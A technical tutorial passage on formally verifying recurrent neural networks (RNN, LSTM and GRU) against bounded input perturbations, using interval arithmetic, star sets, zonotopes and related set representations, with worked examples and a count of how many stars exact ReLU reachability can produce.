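# Verifying recurrent neural networks with star sets and zonotopes

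## Recurrent networks, perturbed sequences and what a certificate says

A recurrent neural network reads a sequence one step at a time. At each step it takes in one input vector, called the frame, and updates an internal vector, called the hidden state, which carries information from earlier frames. Engineers use recurrent networks to recognise speech, predict trajectories and estimate the health of engines and batteries from sensor readings.

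Recurrent networks, like other neural networks, can change their answer after a tiny, well-chosen change to the input. Ryou, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, begin with a speech classifier that should recognise the word "stop" but can output "go" when slight noise is added. Testing can find such failures, but it cannot show that none exist, because the possible changes form a continuum. A formal verifier instead takes the set of all permitted input sequences, computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from them, and checks whether every output in that set favours the right class. If so, it has a certificate, which is a proof that no permitted perturbation changes the predicted class.

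### Three recurrent layers

In what follows $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $h_t$ is the hidden state and $T$ is the number of frames. The matrices $W$ multiply the frame, the matrices $U$ multiply the previous hidden state, and the vectors $b$ are constant offsets (biases); training fixes all of these numbers before verification begins. The sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, tanh squeezes it into the range from −1 to 1, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The plain recurrent layer, in the form that Tran, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Star Reachability*, verify, is one line long:

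$$h_t = \phi(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b)$$

The layer combines the new frame with the old hidden state, adds the bias to get the pre-activation, and applies $\phi$ (ReLU or tanh) to each entry. The initial state $h_0$ is usually the zero vector. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, describes this as a single feed-forward layer that the network applies at every time point, with the old hidden state stacked on the new frame as input. To classify a whole sequence, the network applies a last affine map (a matrix product plus a bias) to the final hidden state, which gives one score per class, $s = W_s h_T + b_s$, and predicts the class with the highest score.

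A plain layer overwrites its content at every step. The long short-term memory layer, or LSTM, instead keeps a second vector, the cell state $c_t$, to which it adds and from which it removes. Pal and Johnson (2023), in *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers*, use the standard equations:

$$\begin{aligned}
i_t &= \sigma(W_i x_t + U_i h_{t-1} + b_i)\\
f_t &= \sigma(W_f x_t + U_f h_{t-1} + b_f)\\
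o_t &= \sigma(W_o x_t + U_o h_{t-1} + b_o)\\
g_t &= \tanh(W_g x_t + U_g h_{t-1} + b_g)\\
c_t &= i_t \odot g_t + f_t \odot c_{t-1}\\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)
\end{aligned}$$

The sign $\odot$ denotes the elementwise product of two vectors. A gate is a vector of sigmoid outputs that scales another vector through this product. The candidate $g_t$ is the new content for the cell state. The input gate $i_t$ sets how much of it is added, the forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the cell state passes to the hidden state. The fifth line adds the scaled candidate to the scaled old cell state, and the sixth produces the hidden state used at the next step. For example, if one entry has $c_{t-1} = 2$, $f_t = 0.9$, $i_t = 0.5$ and $g_t = -0.4$, the new cell value is $1.8 - 0.2 = 1.6$. With $o_t = 0.5$, the hidden value is $0.5 \cdot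 \tanh(1.6)$, about 0.46.

*Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) uses an LSTM variant whose gates also read the cell state, which adds a term to three of the six equations. The verifiers of Pal and Johnson and of Ryou and colleagues work on the version without these terms.

The gated recurrent unit, or GRU, goes back to *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation* (2014), which offered it as a unit in the spirit of the LSTM but simpler to compute. It has two gates and no separate cell state:

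$$\begin{aligned}
r_t &= \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)\\
z_t &= \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)\\
\tilde h_t &= \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)\\
h_t &= (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t
\end{aligned}$$

The reset gate $r_t$ controls how much of the old hidden state goes into the candidate $\tilde h_t$. As the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains, the candidate is computed as in a plain recurrent layer when $r_t$ is near 1, and depends only on the current frame when $r_t$ is near 0. The update gate $z_t$ then combines the old state with the candidate. If an entry of $z_t$ is 0, the corresponding entry of the hidden state does not change at that step.

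Papers define the GRU differently in two details, and a verifier has to use the same definition as the network it checks. Chung and colleagues multiply by the reset gate before the matrix $U_h$, as above. They report that the original unit multiplied by it after the matrix, and that both versions did equally well in their preliminary experiments. The update gate $z_t$ can also weight the old state instead of the candidate. It evidently does so in the 2014 paper that introduced the unit, where the entries with long memory are those whose update gates are mostly active.

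For verification, the important difference is that a plain layer only applies a fixed one-variable function to each pre-activation, while each LSTM or GRU step contains three elementwise products. When the input is uncertain, both factors of such a product can be uncertain too.

### The permitted perturbations

The usual threat model allows each entry of a frame to move by at most $\varepsilon$. Tran and colleagues write the permitted values of frame $t$ as

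$$X_t = \{x'_t : x_t - \varepsilon \le x'_t \le x_t + \varepsilon\},$$

with the inequalities holding entry by entry. The result is a box around the original sequence. A sequence of 10 frames with 12 features each has 120 entries, and its box has $2^{120}$ corners, more than $10^{36}$, before one counts any of the points in between.

Often only part of the sequence is in doubt. Pal, Manzanas Lopez and Johnson (2023), in *Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks using Star-Based Reachability Analysis*, distinguish four cases for sensor data, and Pal and Johnson carry them over to audio:

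| What may move | Entries free to move ($T$ frames, $n$ features) | With $T = 10$, $n = 12$ |
|---|---|---|
| One feature in one frame | $1$ | 1 |
| One feature in all frames | $T$ | 10 |
| All features in one frame | $n$ | 12 |
| All features in all frames | $nT$ | 120 |

Perturbing one feature in all frames models a single noisy sensor, while perturbing all features in one frame models a brief jolt that reaches every sensor. When only one frame is perturbed, its position also matters. If it is the last frame, every earlier hidden state is still known exactly, whereas a change to the first frame propagates through all the remaining steps.

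The same $\varepsilon$ can mean different things in different papers. Pal and colleagues let an entry change by a percentage of its own value, so an entry of zero does not change. Ryou and colleagues state the perturbation in decibels relative to the signal's peak, so −60 dB allows a change of one thousandth of the peak amplitude. They also perturb the raw audio before preprocessing turns it into frames, so the set that reaches their LSTM is no longer a box. Lin and Hong (2026), in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*, also allow other distance measures, with a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each frame.

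### Robustness as a positive margin

Let $j$ be the correct class and $k$ any other. The margin against $k$ is the difference between their scores, $s_j(X) - s_k(X)$. The classifier is locally robust at a sequence if the margin against every other class is positive for every permitted $X$. Pal and Johnson use the scores just before the softmax, the final step that converts scores to probabilities. Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so using the probabilities would give the same verdict on robustness. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) requires only a non-negative margin, which differs from the strict version only when two classes tie.

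A verifier can check the condition in two ways. Lin and Hong compute a lower bound on the right class's score and an upper bound on each rival's, and certify the sequence if the lower bound exceeds every upper bound. Ryou and colleagues bound the difference between the scores directly, which can certify sequences that separate bounds cannot. Suppose the right score is $2 + a$ and the rival's is $1 + a$, where $a$ is uncertain but lies between −1 and 1. The scores range over $[1, 3]$ and $[0, 2]$, which overlap, so separate bounds cannot certify the sequence even though the difference is always 1. Separate bounds treat the two appearances of $a$ as unrelated. This error, called lost dependency, recurs throughout the verification of recurrent networks.

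Local robustness concerns one sequence, so researchers assess a network by repeating the check over a test set. For example, if Tran and colleagues can prove 20 of 25 sequences robust, they report an average robustness of 0.8. Pal and Johnson express this as a percentage and use it as an indicator of global robustness. This reads too much into the percentage, because results for the tested sequences prove nothing about the sequences between them.

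### Sound, complete, and the verdict "unknown"

A sound verifier never certifies a non-robust input as robust, and a complete one always determines whether an input is robust, given enough time. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) also require a sound algorithm to produce only genuine counterexamples. The survey *Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes completeness as ruling out false alarms.

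Which of these a verifier can offer depends on how it computes its output set. The reachable set contains exactly the outputs that permitted inputs can produce. *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020) explains that, when this set is computed exactly, the property holds if the set lies inside the region of acceptable outputs and fails otherwise. Computing the exact set takes a lot of computation, so most verifiers use an over-approximation, which contains the reachable set and possibly other points. If the over-approximation lies inside the acceptable region, so does the reachable set, and the certificate is valid. If it extends outside the region, the points outside may be spurious, meaning that no permitted input produces them.

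A verifier can therefore return three verdicts: "robust", "not robust" and "unknown". "Robust" requires a proof, and "not robust" requires a permitted sequence that the network misclassifies, which anyone can check by running the network on it. "Unknown" covers everything else, including timeouts. The tool NNV, on which both Tran and colleagues and Pal and Johnson build, is designed to return all three. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes NNV's entry in that year's competition. NNV first simulates a fixed number of inputs in search of a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a coarse over-approximation, then a finer one, and finally uses exact analysis where possible. The competition's scoring reflects how much worse the field considers a wrong answer than "unknown". A correct proof or counterexample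 earned 10 points, "unknown" earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the following edition, in Lisbon.

A verifier can return "unknown" for a robust sequence because its bounds are too loose. Lin and Hong construct an example in which the first pass gives the right class a lower bound of 0.18 and the best rival an upper bound of 0.21, so the sequence can't be certified. They then split the range of one pre-activation at zero and bound the two halves separately. The right class's lower bound now exceeds the rival's upper bound on both halves, at 0.23 against 0.19 and 0.27 against 0.17, which proves the sequence robust. Pal and Johnson's robustness value is 1 for a proved sequence and 0 for anything else. The sequences scored 0 can therefore include both fragile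 ones and robust ones that the method failed to prove, so the true share of robust test sequences may be higher than the published percentage.

Complete verification is not always possible when sequences have no fixed length. Bollig proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU states and a sigmoid output, whether some input string scores at least one half. That result does not apply to certifying a single sequence of $T$ frames, for which Tran and colleagues give an exact method for ReLU networks.

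### Interval arithmetic on one small layer

The simplest way to propagate a set through a network is to keep a lower and an upper bound for each entry. For an affine layer $y = Wx + b$, each output is lowest when every input with a positive weight is at its lower bound and every input with a negative weight is at its upper bound. It is highest when these bounds are swapped. For functions that never decrease, such as ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, applying the function to the two input bounds gives the output bounds.

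Take a frame $(1, 2)$ with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, so that $x_1 \in [0.9, 1.1]$ and $x_2 \in [1.9, 2.1]$, and a layer with two outputs:

$$y_1 = x_1 - x_2 \in [-1.2, -0.8], \qquad y_2 = x_1 + x_2 \in [2.8, 3.2].$$

Each interval is exact, but the box they form includes pairs that no input can produce. For example, it allows $y_1 = -1.2$ together with $y_2 = 2.8$, which would need $x_2$ to be 2.1 and 1.9 at once. Suppose the margin is $y_1 + y_2 - 1.65$. The two intervals place it in $[-0.05, 0.75]$, which includes negative values, so the verdict is "unknown". But $y_1 + y_2$ equals $2x_1$, so the margin's true range is $[0.15, 0.55]$ and the input is robust.

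Splitting the range of $x_2$ at 2.0 and repeating the calculation on each half raises the lower bound of the margin to 0.05 in both halves, which certifies the input. Boetius and colleagues describe the general scheme, branch and bound, and note that interval arithmetic with repeated halving of the input box gives a complete verifier. The drawback is the number of boxes, since halving each of the 120 entries of the earlier sequence just once produces $2^{120}$ of them.

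### Why recurrence is harder than depth

Some verifiers unroll a recurrent network, so that one reading ten frames becomes an ordinary network with ten stacked recurrent layers. *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) sorts earlier work into unrolling and invariant inference, which builds a smaller feed-forward network that over-approximates the recurrent one. Tran and colleagues criticize unrolling because the unrolled network soon grows too large, and invariant inference because its errors accumulate over time and can produce an "unknown" result.

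Depth is only one reason recurrent networks are hard to verify. In an ordinary deep network, each layer has its own weights, and the perturbed input usually enters only at the first layer. A recurrent layer applies the same matrix $U$ at every step, so if $U$ stretches the set of hidden states in some direction, it can stretch the set that way again at the next step. Each new frame also adds its own perturbation while the hidden state still carries the effects of earlier ones, along with any looseness in the bounds computed so far.

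The same uncertain quantities also appear in several places within each step. In an LSTM, $h_{t-1}$ enters all four pre-activations, and the step then multiplies the results by one another and by a cell state that depends on the same earlier frames. In a GRU, $h_{t-1}$ is an input to the update gate, which then scales it. Suppose one entry of the old hidden state and of the candidate both equal 1, and the update gate $z$ is somewhere in $[0.4, 0.6]$. The new entry is $(1 - z) \cdot 1 + z \cdot 1$, which is 1 for every $z$. Interval arithmetic bounds the two terms separately, adds $[0.4, 0.6]$ to $[0.4, 0.6]$, and passes $[0.8, 1.2]$ to the next step. Star sets and zonotopes can avoid this loss of precision because they express uncertain entries through shared variables.

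## Star sets and zonotopes as descriptions of hidden states

Interval arithmetic could not certify the two-output layer above because separate intervals for $y_1$ and $y_2$ do not show that both depend on the same $x_2$. A verifier can preserve that link by writing each uncertain input as its nominal value plus a weighted deviation: $x_1 = 1 + 0.1\alpha_1$ and $x_2 = 2 + 0.1\alpha_2$, with both weights in $[-1, 1]$. The outputs are then

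$$y_1 = -1 + 0.1\alpha_1 - 0.1\alpha_2, \qquad y_2 = 3 + 0.1\alpha_1 + 0.1\alpha_2.$$

The weight $\alpha_2$ cancels in the margin $y_1 + y_2 - 1.65$, leaving $0.35 + 0.2\alpha_1$. This gives the margin's true range, $[0.15, 0.55]$, so the input can be certified as robust without splitting.

The pair $(y_1, y_2)$ is now a centre, $(-1, 3)$, plus a weighted sum of two fixed vectors, $(0.1, 0.1)$ and $(-0.1, 0.1)$. Zonotopes and star sets both describe sets this way, but they differ in the conditions they allow on the weights.

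### Definitions

In a zonotope every weight ranges freely over $[-1, 1]$. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, write it as

$$Z = \{\, c + G\epsilon \;:\; \epsilon \in [-1, 1]^m \,\},$$

where $c$ is the centre (not the cell state, which always carries a time index here) and the $m$ columns of the matrix $G$ are the generators. In their 2023 paper on recurrent networks, Tran and colleagues define a star by a centre $c$, a basis matrix $V$ whose columns are the basis vectors, a linear predicate $C\alpha \le d$, and bounds $l$ and $u$ on the predicate variables:

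$$\Theta = \{\, c + V\alpha \;:\; C\alpha \le d,\;\; l \le \alpha \le u \,\}.$$

Each row of $C\alpha \le d$ is one linear inequality on the weights. A zonotope is a star with no such rows, so its predicate is only the box $l_j \le \alpha_j \le u_j$. If the bounds are not −1 and 1, they can be rescaled by substituting $\alpha_j = \tfrac{1}{2}(l_j + u_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}(u_j - l_j)\,\epsilon_j$ and absorbing the constants into the centre and the generators.

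The extra inequalities let stars describe shapes that zonotopes cannot. A zonotope is always symmetric about its centre, because reversing the sign of every weight turns the point $c + G\epsilon$ into its mirror image $c - G\epsilon$. A triangle has no centre of symmetry, so it is not a zonotope, but a star can describe one using two weights in $[-1, 1]$ and the single extra inequality $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$.

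### Where stars come from

Stars were developed for linear systems, physical processes whose state follows linear differential equations. Duggirala and Viswanathan (2016), in *Parsimonious, Simulation based Verification of Linear Systems*, wanted to find every state such a process can reach from a given set of starting states, using as few simulations as possible. One older approach follows each corner of the starting set, and the number of corners can grow exponentially with the dimension. Duggirala and Viswanathan instead used the superposition principle. If $\xi(x, t)$ is the state at time $t$ of a process that started at $x$, then

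$$\xi\Big(x_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\; t\Big) = \xi(x_0, t) + \sum_i \alpha_i \big(\xi(x_0 + v_i, t) - \xi(x_0, t)\big).$$

The weights are the same on both sides. In $n$ dimensions, one simulation from the centre and one from each of $n$ displaced starting points give the new centre and basis vectors, whatever conditions the weights must meet.

Their example is a car with a constant acceleration of 2 that starts at position 3 with speed 3. After two time units it is at position 13 with speed 7. Adding one to the starting position adds one to the final position, and adding one to the starting speed adds one to the final speed and two to the final position. These numbers are the same whether the starting states fill a square or a disc, since only the predicate differs. In the 2016 definition, the predicate could be any condition on the weights, including one that makes the set non-convex.

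Bak and Duggirala (2017), in *Simulation-Equivalent Reachability of Large Linear Systems with Inputs*, extended the method to systems that receive a new uncertain input at each step. They restricted predicates to linear inequalities, the form neural network verifiers now use, and dropped the earlier limit of $n$ basis vectors because every new input adds more. Any bounded set given by linear inequalities can be written as a star set of this kind, with the origin as centre, the unit vectors as basis, and the set's own inequalities as predicate. In these systems, each new state is the old state multiplied by a matrix, plus an uncertain input. A plain recurrent layer computes its pre-activation in the same way. Bak and Duggirala analysed systems with up to 10,914 dimensions, but this scale does not carry over directly to recurrent networks, because their activation functions add constraints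 or relaxations that a linear system does not need.

Tran, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues (2019), in *Star-Based Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, applied star sets to feed-forward ReLU networks. The affine part of a layer maps one star exactly to another, and a ReLU whose input can have either sign splits the star in two.

### Three exact operations

To apply an affine map $y = Ax + q$ to a star, substitute a general point $x = c + V\alpha$:

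$$y = (Ac + q) + (AV)\alpha.$$

The result is a star with centre $Ac + q$, basis $AV$ and the original predicate. The same calculation works for zonotopes, with $G$ in place of $V$. It takes much more computation for polyhedra stored as lists of inequalities or corners, and Tran, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *NNV*, give this as a main reason why their polyhedron method scales poorly.

A half-space is the set of points that satisfy one linear inequality, $a^\top x \le g$. To intersect it with a star, substitute again and move the constants to the right:

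$$(a^\top V)\,\alpha \le g - a^\top c.$$

This is a linear inequality on the weights, so the new star keeps the centre and basis and has one more row in its predicate.

The Minkowski sum of two sets, written $\oplus$, consists of all sums of a point from one set and a point from the other. For stars with centres $c_1, c_2$, bases $V_1, V_2$ and predicates $P_1, P_2$, a general sum is $(c_1 + c_2) + V_1\alpha + V_2\beta$. The result therefore has centre $c_1 + c_2$, basis $[V_1 \; V_2]$ and both predicates, each on its own variables. In a plain recurrent layer, let $\langle c_h, V_h, P_h\rangle$ be the star of the old hidden state and $\langle c_x, V_x, P_x\rangle$ the star of the new frame. The set of pre-activations is then the star with

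$$\text{centre } U c_h + W c_x + b, \qquad \text{basis } [\,U V_h \;\; W V_x\,], \qquad \text{predicate } P_h \wedge P_x.$$

Each frame adds its own predicate variables, so a sequence of 10 frames with 12 perturbed features each ends with 120, plus any that relaxations introduce. Bak and Duggirala note that although the predicate grows at every step, the number of non-zero entries added per step stays constant in their setting, which helps solvers that store only those entries.

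Zonotopes are closed under affine maps and Minkowski sums. However, as *Certified Set Convergence for Piecewise Affine Systems* (2026) notes, the intersection of a zonotope with a half-space is not always a zonotope. For example, imposing $x_1 + x_2 \le 1$ on the square $[-1, 1]^2$ removes the corner $(1, 1)$ but keeps $(-1, -1)$. The resulting pentagon lacks the central symmetry of a zonotope, so any zonotope that covers it must include extra points. Constrained zonotopes remove this limitation by adding linear equations on the weights. According to *Sparsity-Promoting Reachability Analysis and Optimization of Constrained Zonotopes* (2025), they can represent any convex polytope, which makes them as expressive as bounded stars with linear predicates.

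Exact analysis needs intersection because ReLU is linear on each side of zero, so the set has to be cut there. Intersection also gives a direct way to check the final scores. The verifier intersects the output star with the half-space $s_j - s_k \le 0$, where the rival class $k$ ties with or beats the correct class $j$. If no choice of weights satisfies all the inequalities, the intersection is empty and the rival cannot tie or win. If some choice does and every earlier step was exact, the weights identify a permitted input that the network misclassifies or scores as a tie. After an over-approximation, such a point may be spurious. The 2019 paper by Tran and colleagues uses the exact case to construct the complete set of counterexamples.

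A zonotope works as well as a star set for this last check, which only requires showing that the lower bound of $s_j - s_k$ is positive. However, a zonotope cannot store constraints found earlier in the analysis.

### Bounding one entry

Verifiers need lower and upper bounds on individual pre-activations, for instance to decide whether a ReLU input can change sign. For a zonotope, entry $i$ ranges from $c_i - \sum_j |G_{ij}|$ to $c_i + \sum_j |G_{ij}|$. The entry attains both bounds because each weight can take either extreme value independently of the others.

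For a star, the exact range of entry $i$ comes from two linear programs, which minimise and maximise a linear function under linear inequalities:

$$\min_\alpha \,/\, \max_\alpha \;\; c_i + \sum_j V_{ij}\alpha_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad C\alpha \le d,\;\; l \le \alpha \le u.$$

A layer with $n$ entries needs $2n$ of these programs. The alternative is to ignore $C\alpha \le d$ and use only the bounds on the variables:

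$$\begin{aligned}
l^{\text{est}} &= c + \max(0, V)\,l + \min(0, V)\,u,\\
u^{\text{est}} &= c + \max(0, V)\,u + \min(0, V)\,l.
\end{aligned}$$

Here max and min apply to each entry of $V$. This is interval arithmetic on the weights and takes a few matrix-vector products. Its result always contains the exact range, so using it cannot make a verifier unsound.

The triangle of weights from before shows what the estimate can lose. Let both weights lie in $[-1, 1]$ with $\alpha_1 + \alpha_2 \le 0$, and let the hidden state have two entries:

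$$h_1 = 1 + 2\alpha_1 + \alpha_2, \qquad h_2 = \alpha_1 - \alpha_2.$$

| | Estimated range | Range from linear programs |
|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | $[-2, 4]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |
| $h_2$ | $[-2, 2]$ | $[-2, 2]$ |

The estimate reaches $h_1 = 4$ by setting both weights to 1, which violates the predicate's constraint. Under the constraint, the maximum is 2, at $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = -1$. If a classifier's margin were $3 - h_1$, the linear program would give a lower bound of 1 and certify the input, while the estimate would give a lower bound of −1 and the verdict "unknown". The other three linear programs give the same bounds as the estimate. Dropping the constraint turns the star into a zonotope and doubles its area from 6 to 12.

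It therefore makes sense to estimate the range of a ReLU input before computing it exactly with linear programs. If the estimated range lies entirely on one side of zero, the exact range does too, and no linear program is necessary. In their work on recurrent networks, Tran and colleagues use linear programs only for the entries where loose bounds would reduce precision the most.

Bak and Duggirala also reduce computation by splitting one large optimization problem into several small ones. They can do this because the maximum of a linear function over a Minkowski sum of two sets equals the sum of its maxima over each set. In a recurrent network, this works only while no constraint links the variables of different frames. A constraint on the second pre-activation generally involves the variables of both frames, so the problem can no longer be split.

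### Lost dependency

Let $x$ be any number in $[-1, 1]$. Then $x - x$ is 0, but the sets of possible values of $x$ and $-x$ are both $[-1, 1]$, and their Minkowski sum is $[-2, 2]$. The sum pairs $x = 1$ in one set with $x = -1$ in the other, although $x$ is the same number in both. This is the simplest example of lost dependency. The Minkowski sum is an exact operation on sets, but it describes the sum of two uncertain quantities exactly only if they are independent.

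In star form, the error comes from giving the second set a new variable. The Minkowski sum represents $x - x$ as $\alpha - \beta$, with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ both free. If the two stars use the same variables, a verifier should add their basis matrices column by column instead of placing them side by side:

$$(c_1 + V_1\alpha) + (c_2 + V_2\alpha) = (c_1 + c_2) + (V_1 + V_2)\alpha.$$

For $x - x$, the single column becomes $1 - 1 = 0$, and the range is exactly 0. A variable that occurs in only one of the stars gets a column of zeros in the other. *Reachability Analysis of ARMAX Models* (2023) implements this for zonotopes by giving every generator a label. Its exact addition adds generators with equal labels, and equals the Minkowski sum when the two sets share no labels. *Reachability Analysis for Linear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2024) separates only some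 of the shared variables, so the loss is partial and the result is a mixture of exact addition and the Minkowski sum.

Shared variables give the exact result for the GRU update from the previous section. If the update gate is $z = 0.5 + 0.1\alpha$ and the old hidden entry and the candidate both equal 1, the new entry is $(0.5 - 0.1\alpha) + (0.5 + 0.1\alpha) = 1$, whereas interval arithmetic gave $[0.8, 1.2]$. Shared variables are not enough when the gate and the vector it scales are both uncertain, because their product contains terms such as $\alpha_1\alpha_2$, which a star or zonotope cannot represent without a relaxation.

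The states must keep sharing weights from one step to the next. For a system whose next state is $A x_k + B u_k$, Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues (2023) show in *Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* that $x_1$ is described using only the weights of $x_0$ and $u_0$. They call this the memory of zonotopes. A method that replaces the state with fresh bounds at each step loses the shared weights, so a later difference between $x_1$ and $x_0$ has the same error as $x - x$.

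Whether the Minkowski sum loses precision when applied to the frames depends on the threat model. The usual box lets every frame vary independently, so adding the frame's star to that of the old hidden state loses nothing. Suppose instead that a sensor has an unknown but constant offset in $[-1, 1]$, and a layer computes the difference between two consecutive readings, so that the offset cancels. A verifier that gives each frame its own variable obtains an uncertainty of $[-2, 2]$, which is sound but loose, while one that shares a single variable across all frames obtains 0.

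### Hybrid zonotopes and DeepPoly-style bounds

Stars with linear predicates are convex, meaning that they contain the whole line segment between any two of their points. The exact reachable set of a ReLU network often is not. Bird, Pangborn and colleagues (2021), in *Hybrid zonotopes*, handle such sets by adding binary weights, which can only be −1 or 1. In the notation of Ortiz and colleagues, a hybrid zonotope is

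$$\{\, c + G^c\xi^c + G^b\xi^b \;:\; \xi^c \in [-1,1]^{n_g},\;\; \xi^b \in \{-1,1\}^{n_b},\;\; A^c\xi^c + A^b\xi^b = b \,\}.$$

A hybrid zonotope with no binary weights is a constrained zonotope, and if it also has no equations, it is an ordinary zonotope. In one dimension, $\xi^c + 2\xi^b$ describes two intervals, $[-3, -1]$ and $[1, 3]$. In general, the set is a union of up to $2^{n_b}$ constrained zonotopes, some of which may be empty. The linear definition of a star excludes hybrid zonotopes, but the wide definition of 2016 would include them if it did not limit the number of basis vectors, since it permits the predicate "this weight is −1 or 1".

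Ortiz and colleagues prove that a feed-forward ReLU network with $N$ neurons has an exact description with $N$ binary weights, whereas an exact analysis by splitting can produce up to $2^N$ stars. The description is compact, but computing a bound from it is still hard because a solver may have to search many combinations of the binary weights. *pyspect* (2025) adds that hybrid zonotopes can gain both binary and continuous weights over time, which increases the computation needed for later steps.

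DeepPoly, a verifier for feed-forward networks, takes the opposite approach and stores less than a star. For each neuron $y$ it keeps one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier neurons $x$:

$$\underline{a}^\top x + \underline{b} \;\le\; y \;\le\; \overline{a}^\top x + \overline{b}.$$

To compute numerical bounds, the verifier replaces each earlier neuron with its lower or upper bound, depending on the sign of its coefficient, until only inputs remain. This requires no linear programming. Suppose $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$, a neuron satisfies $0 \le y \le 0.5x + 0.5$, and the next layer computes $y - x$. Substitution gives $-x \le y - x \le 0.5 - 0.5x$, so the range is $[-1, 1]$, while separate intervals would give $[-1, 2]$. If $y \ge x$ also holds, a star can store this third inequality and raise the lower bound to 0. DeepPoly-style bounds cannot store it as well because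 they keep only one lower bound per neuron.

These bounds amount to a star with two inequalities per neuron. A zonotope that relaxes a neuron also encloses it between two linear bounds, but they must be parallel. Neither method is always tighter than the other. Tran and colleagues tested both in NNV on 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. For one safety property, exact analysis proved 42 networks safe in 470 seconds. Approximate stars proved 32 in 19 seconds, zonotopes proved 1 in 5 seconds, and DeepPoly-style bounds proved none in 7 seconds. For another property, DeepPoly-style bounds did better than zonotopes, proving 10 or 19 networks safe (the paper's table and text disagree) against 2, while approximate stars proved 29. The team that developed the star method implemented all the competing representations, and the networks were feed-forward, so the figures are only a rough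 guide to how well each representation would work on a recurrent network.

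## Recurrent layers with ReLU: exact and relaxed reachability

The affine part of a recurrent layer maps stars to stars exactly, and ReLU is linear on each side of zero. A verifier can therefore compute the exact set of hidden states of a plain ReLU layer at every step, provided it has enough computing resources to split that set into more and more pieces. In 2023, Tran and colleagues used this idea to build a verification method for recurrent networks, along with a version that needs less computation and keeps a single star per step.

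### One exact step

Let $H_{t-1}$ be the set of hidden states after step $t-1$, and $X_t$ the set of permitted values of frame $t$. The next set of hidden states is

$$H_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\big((U H_{t-1} + b) \oplus W X_t\big), \qquad H_0 = \{0\}.$$

The Minkowski sum is exact under the usual threat model because frame $t$ can take any value in its box regardless of the earlier frames, so its predicate variables are new.

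This argument covers a single recurrent layer. If a network stacks two, the second layer combines its own previous state with the first layer's new state, and both depend on the same earlier frames. A Minkowski sum would treat the two states as independent and give only an over-approximation. Tran and colleagues write out the recursion for one layer and do not explain how they handle the two-layer networks in their experiments.

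The verifier applies ReLU to one entry at a time. Let $[l, u]$ be the range of pre-activation $i$ over a star.

- If $l \ge 0$, the star stays as it is.
- If $u \le 0$, the verifier sets entry $i$ of the centre and row $i$ of the basis matrix to zero.
- If $l < 0 < u$, the verifier intersects the star with the half-space where the entry is non-negative and keeps the result. It also intersects the star with the opposite half-space and sets the entry to zero there. One star becomes two, each with one more constraint.

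A quick estimate of the range is enough for this test. If the estimate straddles zero but the true range does not, one of the two new stars is empty, which takes extra time but leaves the result exact.

*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) uses a toy network that makes the procedure easy to follow. The network has one hidden unit, $h_t = \mathrm{ReLU}(h_{t-1} + x_t)$, and every input lies in $[-3, 3]$. The task is to determine whether the hidden state can reach 16 within five steps.

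Each input can be written as $x_t = 3\alpha_t$ with $\alpha_t \in [-1, 1]$. At step 1 the pre-activation is $3\alpha_1$, which ranges over $[-3, 3]$, so the star splits. One half has $h_1 = 3\alpha_1$ with $\alpha_1 \ge 0$, and the other has $h_1 = 0$ with $\alpha_1 \le 0$. At step 2 the pre-activation is $3\alpha_1 + 3\alpha_2 \in [-3, 6]$ on the first half and $3\alpha_2 \in [-3, 3]$ on the second. Both split again, which makes four stars, and after five steps there are 32. In 16 of them $h_5 = 0$, and these differ only in their predicates, which correspond to different input histories. The largest value of $h_5$ in any star is 15, so the state cannot reach 16 within five steps.

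The exact method can describe every input sequence that violates a property because every star keeps the variables of all the frames so far. The verifier intersects an output star with the unsafe region and applies the resulting predicate to the original frames. Any values of the variables that satisfy this predicate determine all $T$ frames together. Picking each frame separately from its own range would ignore the constraints that link the frames, so the sequence might not violate the property.

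### How many stars the exact method can produce

Suppose the layer has $n$ hidden units and the network has $p$ outputs. Each hidden unit can at most double the number of stars, so step 1 produces up to $2^n$. Step 2 starts from each of these and can again multiply their number by $2^n$, giving $2^{2n}$, and after $T$ steps there can be $2^{Tn}$. Tran and colleagues also apply ReLU to the outputs, which adds a factor of up to $2^p$. That factor enters only once, because the outputs do not feed back into the hidden state. The worst case is therefore

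$$2^{Tn + p} \text{ stars.}$$

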